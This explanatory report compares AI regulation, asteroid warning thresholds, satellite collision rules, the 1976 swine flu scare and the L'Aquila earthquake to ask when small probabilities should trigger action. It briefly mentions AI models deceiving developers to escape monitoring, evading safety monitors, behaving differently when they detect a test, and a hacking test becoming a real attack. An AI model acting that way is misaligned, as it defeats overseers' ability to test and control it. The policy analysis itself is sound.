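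Both states' laws focus on disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the bills before they became law and found that this focus was partly a response to the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that relied more on liability. Large developers, defined in California as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish their security measures and their policies for assessing and reducing risk. They must also describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous models and publish a report when they release a new model.

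Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Most incidents qualify only if they cause actual harm, such as a death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify. Because most reports would come after harm has occurred, they could help prevent another disaster but would rarely give early warning.

Neither law sets a probability at which a developer must act. The phrase "foreseeable and material" excludes far-fetched risks, but the cutoff could be a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe or a 20 percent chance. The phrase determines which risks a company must address in its documents, not when the company must hold back a model. New York's legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of any model posing an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. That standard had no number either, and the final law dropped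 the ban.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. The state can penalize a company that ignores its own trigger, but it can't object that the trigger is too high. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. In 2025 Anthropic weakened its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Under SB 53, which wasn't yet in force, it could have waited until three weeks after the release to explain why.

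### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | What the developer must satisfy |
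|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | Government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

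The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models.

MONITOR puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can't release a model until the government approves it. Under a power to block, a model can go ahead unless the government objects. But the burden of proof matters less than how sure the decision-maker has to be. Suppose the law sets a standard of proof, and the question is whether a model has a dangerous capability:

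| Certainty required | Government must prove danger: release blocked above | Developer must prove safety: release blocked above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 95% | 95% | 5% |

If the standard of proof is "more likely than not", it makes almost no difference who has the burden. A model with a 47 percent chance of being dangerous goes on sale whether the developer must prove it safe or the government must prove it dangerous. If the law requires 95 percent certainty, that model is blocked only when the developer has the burden. A licensing law that accepts weak evidence of safety could therefore be less cautious than a law that lets the government block a model on modest suspicion.

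According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed "unacceptably dangerous". That phrase, like "acceptable" in the European code, is compatible with almost any probability. But a government official would interpret the Act's phrase and could apply the same interpretation to every company.

The choice of testers also affects the result. Supporters of private verifiers argue that fixed rules go out of date, and that competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes would adapt faster. But developers might look for the most lenient verifier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing an earlier plan for federal oversight, pointed out that with only about five frontier labs, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It also warned that a government approval requirement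 is only as effective as the agency's capacity to keep up with releases. If MONITOR passed and the agency fell behind, it would have to delay harmless models or approve models it hadn't properly examined.

The SAFE AI Act would also cover the period before release. It would let the Commerce Department's AI center, CAISI, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The speed of progress would trigger such a limit, so the government wouldn't have to prove that any particular model was dangerous. The Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to begin.

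### Limits shared by the industry

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another way to avoid estimating the danger of each model. In November 2026 he published figures on the company's progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He suggested that developers agree on "common limits", based partly on these measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone".

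The measurement is called *loss*, and it is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next in text it hasn't seen. People often convert it into *perplexity*:

perplexity = *e*^loss

When the loss is averaged over tokens and measured in natural logarithms, a perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

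A limit of this kind would give companies a number they could check during training, before anyone knew what the finished model could do. Developers would have to show better monitoring before going past it. A shared limit would also reduce the problem of a careful company holding back while its rivals continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped the field would agree to such limits. A few days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

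Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but thought that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives figures from Kaplan's comparison, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

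| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan describes loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", which is a serious defect because a safety limit needs an upper bound. A company that can't cross the limit also has a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may create behavior that is harder to control. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

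Pachocki had acknowledged that the measure misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare across companies. Mowshowitz says comparison is hard because companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could game the limit, for example with a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would understate its capability. They still think a limit would be good, especially as one part of a larger set of rules.

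According to Faisal, Kaplan's alternative would have companies measure a model's capabilities after all its training, test whether it could evade safety monitors, and track how much AI was speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measurements match the danger better than Pachocki's simpler measure, loss, because the capability score provides evidence about *p*, the probability that the model has a dangerous capability, and the monitoring tests provide evidence about *e*, the share of harm that safeguards prevent. But all three are harder to measure than loss, which is the difficulty Pachocki's measure was meant to avoid. METR and Anthropic had already struggled to establish whether the pace of AI progress had doubled.

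It is probably best to use a loss limit to trigger closer examination, and to decide separately whether to proceed, based on Kaplan's broader measures. A crude number can safely start an inquiry, but it would be a poor reason to approve a model because capability can increase substantially while loss stays the same, as o3 shows.

### Who should set the trigger

The main argument for regulators is that a company bears only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe, so it has reason to set its trigger too high. Companies can also move a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. xAI dropped both of its numerical limits after ten months, and Anthropic changed its novel-weapons threshold two weeks before releasing Claude Mythos 5. Each change may have had good reasons, but neither company needed permission from anyone who represented the people at risk.

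In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. The letter's main point, that a company can stop voluntary disclosures whenever it likes, is correct. Its complaint about secrecy is only partly fair, since OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed a good deal that embarrassed them. Anthropic itself writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments need a larger role.

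Developers can reply that nobody yet knows how to write a good trigger into law. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A test that a legislature chose today might soon be too easy to separate safe models from dangerous ones. Most of the SAFE AI Act would start only after eighteen months, which is a long time in AI. In June 2025, OpenAI hadn't yet classified any model as "High" in biology. In the eighteen months since, it has released several that it rates "Critical" in cybersecurity.

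California's SB 53 may already be outdated. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer. If Anthropic's count includes all the training that the law counts, many of the world's most capable models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it has probably held up better, but it could also come to exclude highly capable models.

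Regulators' incentives are imperfect too. The public will blame an agency that approves a model used in an attack, but few people will notice if withholding a model delays a medicine or keeps defenders from fixing a software flaw. That could lead regulators to set the trigger probability too low. They could also set it too high if politicians see AI mainly as a race with other countries.

Developers have a good case for choosing the tests, but it doesn't follow that they should choose how much risk other people must accept. Tests go out of date as models improve, but a limit such as a 1 in 500 annual chance of causing an epidemic does not, because it concerns the harm and not the technology. The same is true of the required certainty. If a regulator requires developers to be 95 percent sure a model is below a threshold, they can use whatever tests are best at the time.

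The European code already requires companies to estimate the harm, justify their margins and send their reasoning to the AI Office. If the Commission also set the acceptable risk and the required certainty, developers could still adopt better tests as soon as they existed, but they couldn't relax the standard just before a release. The regulator would still need its own experts and access to the models, because companies could bias their estimates in their own favor.

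## Asteroid 2024 YR4: a warning system that acts at 1 percent

Space agencies have agreed in advance on the impact probabilities that call for action, and they leave astronomers free to use the best measurements available. No law yet does both for AI. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories with the centers that calculate orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the agencies that could send a spacecraft to study or deflect an asteroid. The United Nations has endorsed both groups.

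### The three triggers

IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)* (2017) sets out three responses, each with its own trigger:

| Response | Probability of impact | Size of asteroid | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning from IAWN | Above 1% | Above 10 meters | Any |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Above 1% | Above 50 meters | Within 50 years |
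| Planning for emergencies on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 meters | Within 20 years |

The size limits depend on the damage an asteroid could cause and how people could respond. Most objects larger than 10 meters could send a blast or fragments to the surface. The 20-meter limit is a response to the asteroid of about 18 meters that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring more than 1,500 people. Agencies wouldn't launch a mission against an asteroid that small.

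SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* describes the 1 percent figure as a compromise between alarmism and warning too late, and as a number that individuals and governments can understand. The figure didn't come from a calculation of costs and losses.

Planning for space missions starts at a lower probability than planning on the ground, even though a mission would cost far more than an evacuation plan. The lower threshold is reasonable because it triggers only planning, which is cheap, and a spacecraft takes years to build. Emergency planners can wait until astronomers have a better idea of where the asteroid might land.

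### From discovery to all-clear

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after the asteroid passed Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. Monitoring centers at NASA, at the European Space Agency (ESA) and in Italy soon estimated that it had about a 0.05 percent chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032. At that level the response was routine, and observers kept measuring the asteroid's position.

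The estimated probability of impact kept rising. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA's planetary defense office, reports that in late January NASA's center put it at 0.5 percent and ESA's at 0.99 percent. The centers discussed questions such as how much weight to give less reliable observations. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) says they accepted minor differences but agreed that they should all cross 1 percent at the same time. They kept their separate methods, and on January 27 all three centers' estimates were above 1 percent.

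Two days later IAWN issued its first warning outside an exercise. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave a 1.3 percent probability of impact, a size of 40 to 90 meters, and possible blast damage up to 50 km from the impact site. The strip of possible impact sites ran from the eastern Pacific across South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. The probability that anyone would be hurt was lower than 1.3 percent, because the asteroid might have hit the ocean.

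The asteroid also met all three conditions for mission planning, but on February 5 SMPAG decided it was too early to recommend any missions. Telescopes could follow the asteroid until April or May, and the group expected to know much more by then. The decision broke no rule, because the thresholds are only recommendations.

Waiting could have mattered here, although it usually makes sense to wait for easily obtained evidence before making an expensive commitment. NASA engineers later worked out that a reconnaissance spacecraft could in theory leave in December 2025 and reach the asteroid in early 2027. Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said current technology didn't allow a mission to be ready so quickly. Waiting until the end of April would have used up more than a quarter of the time available. An earlier start would have cost only a few engineers' salaries, and some engineers did begin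 studying missions informally.

IAWN planned its own next steps better. At a meeting on February 4, it agreed to issue another notice if the impact probability rose above 10 percent, fell below 1 percent, or was still above 1 percent when the asteroid faded from view (IAWN, 2025).

The probability peaked on February 18, at 3.1 percent by NASA's calculation, 2.8 percent by ESA's and 2.3 percent by the Italian center's. Observers had lost about a week to the full moon, and by then only larger telescopes could see the asteroid (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, 2026). The next day, observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved ESA's figure (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, 2025). On February 24, IAWN put the probability at 0.004 percent and gave the all-clear (IAWN, *Final Notification*, 2025).

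### Why the probability rose before it fell

Telescopes measure an asteroid's position imperfectly, so astronomers calculate a range of possible orbits. Those orbits put the asteroid somewhere in a long, thin region of space on the date of its encounter with Earth. The probability of impact is roughly the share of that region that Earth covers.

Suppose the region is 1.3 million km long, every position in it is equally likely, and the Earth, about 13,000 km wide, is somewhere inside it. The probability of impact is 1 percent. Now better observations shrink the region to a third of its length. There is a one in three chance that the Earth is still inside, in which case it covers three times as large a share and the probability rises to 3 percent. There is a two in three chance that the Earth is now outside, and the probability falls to zero. The average of the possible new probabilities equals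 the old one:

(1/3 × 3%) + (2/3 × 0%) = 1%

If astronomers' calculations are correct, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 3 percent chance of impact will miss. Astronomers should therefore often see the probability rise to 3 percent and then fall to near zero.

The same reasoning limits how often a probability should rise sharply. If a probability *p* is well calibrated, the chance that it will ever reach a higher level *x* is at most *p*/*x*. An asteroid at 1.3 percent has at most a 13 percent chance of reaching 10 percent, the trigger for planning on the ground. If such asteroids reached 10 percent more often, more than 1.3 percent of them would hit the Earth, and the original figure would have been too low. In its first notice, IAWN said the probability might climb to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely drop below 1 percent.

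When an asteroid is going to hit, the estimated probability of impact keeps climbing. *Systematic ranging and late warning asteroid impacts* (2015) reconstructs the case of 2008 TC3, a small asteroid that hit the Earth. The paper's estimates from 43 minutes of observations ranged from 0.35 to 67 percent, depending on the assumptions. With 99 minutes, every estimate was at least 96 percent.

A low probability can also reflect how little evidence there is. In late December, the estimated chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth was 0.05 percent because the region of possible positions was enormous. Two months later it was 0.004 percent because that region had become much smaller and moved off the Earth. Both probabilities are tiny, but in December it was well worth pointing more telescopes at the asteroid.

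### The chance of hitting the Moon

The observations that ruled out an impact on Earth left a chance of about 4 percent that the asteroid would hit the Moon. IAWN had no instructions to monitor lunar impacts, so its triggers didn't apply. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a collision would release as much energy as 6.5 million tons of TNT and leave a crater about 1 km wide. Debris escaping from the Moon might also have threatened satellites.

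Telescopes on the ground couldn't see the asteroid again until 2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope found it in February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results, which show how abruptly a probability can change. Before the new images, the asteroid's predicted position along the main line of uncertainty had a standard deviation of 23,000 km. To hit the Moon, the asteroid had to pass through a 2,630 km stretch of that line, centered about 10,000 km from the best estimate. A bell curve gives that stretch a probability of about 4.2 percent, close to the official 4.3 percent.

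The new images reduced the standard deviation to 720 km and put the best estimate some 20,000 km, or 28 standard deviations, from the nearest edge of the Moon's stretch, which rules out a collision. The asteroid should pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's center. If the new best estimate had been in the middle of the stretch, the probability of a lunar impact would have risen to about 93 percent. As NASA (2026) pointed out, the asteroid's path hadn't shifted; astronomers had only learned more precisely where it was going.

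### What the alarm cost

Nobody has published a total cost for the response to 2024 YR4. Borzych counts more than 500 observations from at least 63 observatories and other facilities. Most of these telescopes would have been running anyway, so the main loss was the other astronomy they could have done. Webb's February 2026 images took eight exposures of about 75 minutes each, roughly 10 hours in all. NASA also considered using its Lucy spacecraft, then on its way to other asteroids, but Lucy's team warned of significant risks and costs. Ground telescopes could provide a similar improvement within a month, so NASA never made a formal request.

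The publicity caused some confusion. One newspaper redrew a map of the possible impact sites to include countries that weren't on the original, and others copied it. But nobody evacuated a city or launched a spacecraft, so the false alarm caused little disruption.

The 2024 YR4 warning was also the kind of false alarm the system should produce. An asteroid of this size hits the Earth about once in 5,000 years, so by Farnocchia's reckoning a 1 percent chance of an impact should come up about once in 50 years. Over 5,000 years, there would be about 100 such warnings and one impact.

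The rule could work less well for smaller asteroids. Objects of about 10 meters hit the Earth roughly once a decade. If astronomers detected all of them early enough, the same arithmetic would give ten warnings a year, most of them about asteroids that could do little damage. New telescopes should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current ones do. Small asteroids also fade sooner. De Wit and colleagues calculate that a 10-meter object on the same orbit as 2024 YR4 would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes in early February, while its impact probability was still above 1 percent. IAWN may eventually need a higher trigger for the smallest asteroids to keep people from ignoring its warnings.

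### Why satellites move at 1 in 10,000

Many satellite operators consider a maneuver when the chance of a collision with another satellite or a piece of debris reaches about 1 in 10,000, a hundredth of IAWN's 1 percent threshold.

The difference is mostly due to cost. Under the cost-loss formula, if a collision would destroy a satellite worth, say, $500 million, moving it at a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 is worthwhile as long as the maneuver costs less than $50,000. A small change of orbit needs only a little fuel and staff time, whereas a mission to deflect an asteroid would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

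Under NASA's rules, the International Space Station moves to avoid a collision if the probability is above 1 in 100,000, provided that moving won't significantly disrupt its work. Above 1 in 10,000, it moves unless the maneuver would put the crew at additional risk. A collision would be equally dangerous in both cases, but NASA accepts significant disruption only at the higher probability.

If operators set the trigger much lower, they would use up their fuel and repeatedly interrupt their work to avoid harmless close approaches. They also have to watch for low probabilities that come from poor tracking, where the right response is to track the debris better. When an operator knows only roughly where a piece of debris is, its possible positions cover so much space that the calculated chance of a collision may be well below 1 in 10,000, even if the two objects are on course to hit each other.

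### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers could copy the tiers. IAWN and SMPAG chose their triggers years before 2024 YR4 was discovered, and they attached the least demanding response, a warning, to a low probability. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose but have no published probability. Asteroid warning also has a rule for ending an alarm, and three centers that calculate the odds separately, none of which has a commercial interest in a low estimate. Putting a number in a policy makes a decision not to act visible but doesn't prevent it. The weak point in the asteroid system was mission planning, where SMPAG decided to wait even though its published trigger had been met.

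The probabilities themselves would be much harder for an AI lab to copy, because astronomers have tested how large their errors are. When Webb found 2024 YR4 after months out of sight, it was only half a standard deviation from its predicted position. *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment* (2021) compares NASA's current method with direct simulations and an older system. *NEOForCE* (2025), an independent system, found nearly all the possible impacts on NASA's list with probabilities above 1 in 10 million. Nobody has comparable evidence on how well a model's score on a virology test predicts how much it would help a real attacker. An estimate that a model has a 3 percent chance of being dangerous depends much more on judgment than the 3 percent estimate for 2024 YR4 did.

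Observing an asteroid also doesn't change it, but an AI model may detect a test and behave differently. A test of hacking ability can turn into a real attack, as OpenAI found in July 2026. SMPAG also knew roughly when the decisive observations would arrive, while an AI developer waiting for better evidence often doesn't know when it will come.

Alarming impact probabilities usually go away for asteroids, because each asteroid is already on a path that will either hit or miss, and most paths miss. The estimated probability that a single finished AI model is dangerous can behave similarly under repeated testing, rising after one result and collapsing after the next. But when the estimate rises from one model to its successor, the likely reason is that the new model is more capable. Further testing may show that the new model is still safe, but the developer has no reason to expect the trend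 across models to reverse, so it would be dangerous to assume that the alarm will pass.

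## Swine flu in 1976 and L'Aquila in 2009: opposite decisions on small probabilities

When asteroid 2024 YR4 looked dangerous, astronomers published the probability of an impact and revised it as evidence came in. In two earlier scares, the people who had to act never got a usable probability. A new flu virus appeared in the United States in 1976, and a swarm of small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila in early 2009. In both cases, most experts thought a disaster was possible but unlikely. The American government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a pandemic that never came. An Italian official told the people of L'Aquila that there was no danger, and six days later an earthquake killed 309 people.

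### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the flu in the camp was an ordinary strain, but on February 12 the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of the men, including the one who died. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, written at the request of the next administration's health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) use official files and interviews to reconstruct what followed.

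There were good reasons to worry. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, so it was passing from person to person. Hardly anyone under 50 would have had antibodies against it. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans.

There were also reasons for doubt. By early March investigators had found only 13 sick men and one death, all at Fort Dix. They had looked in the surrounding towns, at other Army camps and abroad, and found no other human outbreak. Even inside the camp, the ordinary strain seemed to have displaced the new one.

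### Advice without a number

On March 10 the CDC's vaccine advisers met to decide what to recommend. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2 and 20 percent, but they didn't tell one another, because they regarded these figures as personal judgments and not science. The estimate then changed as it moved up the government:

| Date in 1976 | Who | Chance of an epidemic |
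|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Most of the advisers, privately | 2 to 20 percent |
| March 13 | CDC director David Sencer, in a memo | "a strong possibility" |
| March 15 | A health official, answering health secretary David Mathews | "Unknown" |
| March 15 | Mathews, writing to the budget director | There "will be" a major epidemic |
| March 24 | President Gerald Ford, to the public | "a very real possibility" |

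Mathews also wrote that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. He had assumed that it would spread and be as deadly as in 1918, although the advisers had mostly expected something milder. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that if there was a 2 percent chance of a pandemic, and a 2 percent chance that a pandemic would be as severe as in 1918, the chance of one that severe was 1 in 2,500.

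Nobody seems to have been lying. Sencer wanted to make the strongest case for a program he believed in. Mathews thought that "unknown" had to mean more than zero, and that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the risk had been only "two or five percent". Reuel Stallones, one of the advisers, described the committee's reasoning as a table with four boxes, showing a pandemic or no pandemic, each with or without a program. Public health suffered avoidable harm only if there was a pandemic and no program. That argument treats the cost of the program as zero, and under the cost-loss rule a free precaution is worth taking at any probability above zero.

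Ford called a group of experts to the White House to find out whether they disagreed. He asked for objections and offered to hear doubts in private, but nobody took up the offer. One attendee later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was clearly real. Russell Alexander of the University of Washington, the most persistent doubter among the CDC's advisers, was not invited.

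The lack of a probability estimate did more harm in July, when the program was in trouble and Ford asked whether anything had changed. Theodore Cooper, the senior health official under Mathews, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. This was accurate, but most specialists thought the probability had been falling every week, since nobody had found another case. Neustadt and Fineberg wrote that "there can be no fall-off from 'unknown.'" The phrase "cannot rule out", which Anthropic and OpenAI have used about their models, has the same problem because it stays true as a probability falls from 20 percent to 1 percent.

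### The option to stockpile

Alexander wanted the government to make the vaccine but wait for evidence of spread before giving it to 200 million people. At the March meeting, he asked what evidence should make the government switch from vaccinating everybody to stockpiling. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered.

Manufacturing was urgent because drug companies grew flu vaccine in eggs and had to order the eggs within about two weeks. Vaccination couldn't begin until summer at the earliest. Sencer's memo nevertheless combined manufacturing and vaccination into a single "go or no go" decision, and White House staff saw no reason to make the president decide twice.

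The CDC had a serious argument against waiting. A vaccine takes about two weeks to give protection, while flu makes people ill within days, and air travelers could carry the virus across the country before a campaign got going. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, also came out for stockpiling in June. CDC staff estimated that month that vaccinating the country would take two to three months. A pandemic strain could be widespread in less than two. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the staff's estimate was too pessimistic because it assumed that clinics would have to recruit many of their workers after the emergency began and would close on Sundays. Some skeptical state officials said they could have vaccinated everyone within six weeks to two months if the virus had reappeared.

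As a rough calculation, suppose a pandemic would kill 50,000 Americans, vaccinating in advance would prevent half of those deaths, and waiting for a second outbreak would prevent only a quarter. Vaccinating early then saves 12,500 more lives if the pandemic comes, or 250 on average if its probability is 2 percent. By later estimates, the vaccine's side effects killed about 20 of the 40 million people who received it. On these figures, the CDC was right that vaccinating early was better than waiting, if the probability was still 2 percent when the vaccine was ready.

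But the government didn't have to settle that in March, because by October it would know whether the virus had spread during the southern hemisphere's winter. If the probability had fallen to 0.1 percent by then, early vaccination would save only about 12 lives on average, fewer than the side effects would kill. The two numbers are equal at a probability of 0.16 percent. Stockpiling wouldn't have saved much money, since the vaccine made up $100 million of the $134 million that Sencer asked for, but it would have let officials use six months of evidence before exposing anybody to an unknown side effect.

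Neustadt and Fineberg would have accepted a mass program if its starting date had depended on a trigger everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They suspected doctors would keep refusing to state probabilities, so they recommended instead asking Alexander's question before any such decision, which was what evidence would change the plan and what the new plan would be.

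### Vaccination and the halt

The program ran into several problems. Trials showed that a single dose didn't work well for children. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who then refused to bottle the vaccine. Congress was reluctant to help until early August, when a mysterious disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. Laboratories soon established that it wasn't swine flu, but by then Congress was close to passing a bill that made the federal government the defendant in any lawsuits.

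Vaccination began on October 1. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died shortly after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programs. The deaths were almost certainly a coincidence. A CDC official estimated that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies died each day, so in a campaign this large, some people were bound to die soon after vaccination. The agency had expected such deaths but hadn't prepared the public for them, partly because it feared discouraging people from getting vaccinated.

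By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Doctors had begun to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis, among people who had recently had the shot. The head of the CDC's surveillance system had listed the syndrome in advance as a possible side effect but did not know how common it would be. Early data suggested that vaccination multiplied the risk by about 11. The risk for a vaccinated person was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death was 1 in 2 million. Across 40 million people, those rates imply roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths.

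The government suspended the program on December 16. During a pandemic, few people would have refused the vaccine over a risk that small, but nobody was catching swine flu. A few weeks later, another strain of flu broke out in a Miami nursing home, and the only vaccine against it came mixed with the swine flu vaccine. The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, released the mixture for elderly people and others at high risk. The risk of the side effect hadn't changed, but these people now faced a real chance of catching flu.

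### The swarm at L'Aquila

Small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila in January 2009. Some were strong enough that schools evacuated. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, added to the tension by predicting earthquakes from radon gas measurements. At least two of his predictions were false alarms, and there is no evidence that he gave the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake.

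On March 30 the strongest shock so far reached about magnitude 4. The next day Italy's Civil Protection Department convened its national commission on major risks. The commission saw no reason to consider a series of small earthquakes "a sure precursor of a strong event", according to *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the report of an international panel that the Italian government set up after the disaster. The commission's statement was correct, but residents deciding where to sleep needed to know how far the risk had risen and what they could do about it.

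Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. This was wrong, because an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about a thousand times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.3, so a few months of small shocks can't release the energy of a large one. If anything, small earthquakes make a large one more likely, because earthquakes tend to cluster.

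Two more shocks came late on April 5 and early on April 6, before the main earthquake struck at 3:32 in the morning. Many local people habitually went outdoors after a tremor, and some did so that night. PreventionWeb's *Ten years after the 6 April 2009 L'Aquila earthquake* suggests that the death toll could have been much higher without the warning these shocks gave. Relatives of some of the dead later told a court that their families had stayed inside because of the official reassurance.

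### How likely was a large earthquake?

No official body had published a probability. Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, later calculated what several models would have shown just before the main shock:

| Model | Chance of magnitude 6.3 or above within a day |
|---|---|
| Long-term average (once in about 1,200 years) | 0.0002% |
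| Two standard clustering models | 0.005% and 0.01% |
| Model that also tracks the mix of small and larger shocks | 0.45% |

In the standard clustering models, any earthquake can trigger others. By their estimates, the danger had risen to between 20 and 45 times its normal level, but the daily chance of a large earthquake was still 1 in 10,000 or lower.

The much higher figure comes from a change in the swarm. Normally, each one-point increase in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. In the last week before the disaster, it made them only about 4.6 times rarer, so larger shocks made up an unusually high share of the swarm. The model extends this pattern from magnitude 1.3, the smallest that the instruments recorded reliably, up to 6.3. Over those five points, a factor of 10 gives one large earthquake for every 100,000 small ones, while a factor of 4.6 gives one for every 2,000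 or so, about 50 times as many.

Nobody could have relied on that figure in April 2009. Gulia and colleagues built their model knowing the outcome, and they say it needs testing on many other swarms, including ones that no large earthquake followed. The model also extrapolates a pattern among 100 recent small shocks far beyond their range. An error of one standard error in that pattern alone would change the figure by a factor of almost two.

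### Whether to evacuate

van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2009), in *Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions*, proposed a way to turn such forecasts into decisions. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the probability of another earthquake from the recent ones. After a moderate earthquake, there is a 2 to 5 percent chance of one at least as large.
2. Use local soil conditions and the types of building in the area to estimate how many people it would kill or injure.
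3. Compare the expected loss with the cost of a precaution.

In 2010, van Stiphout and colleagues applied this to L'Aquila in *Are short-term evacuations warranted?* As Gulia and colleagues summarize the study, the swarm had clearly raised the probability, but not enough to justify evacuating even the vulnerable buildings. The study concluded that evacuation is rarely worth its cost, and that precautions should concentrate on the weakest buildings and the poorest ground.

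Gulia and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer estimates of shaking and casualties. They valued a life at $1 million, assumed that 80 percent of residents would be at home, and tried evacuation costs of $20, $50 and $500 per person per day. They considered only people in the most fragile houses, such as those built of dry stone or mud brick. With their own higher forecast, evacuating these people would have been justified three days before the earthquake at a cost of $50 per person per day.

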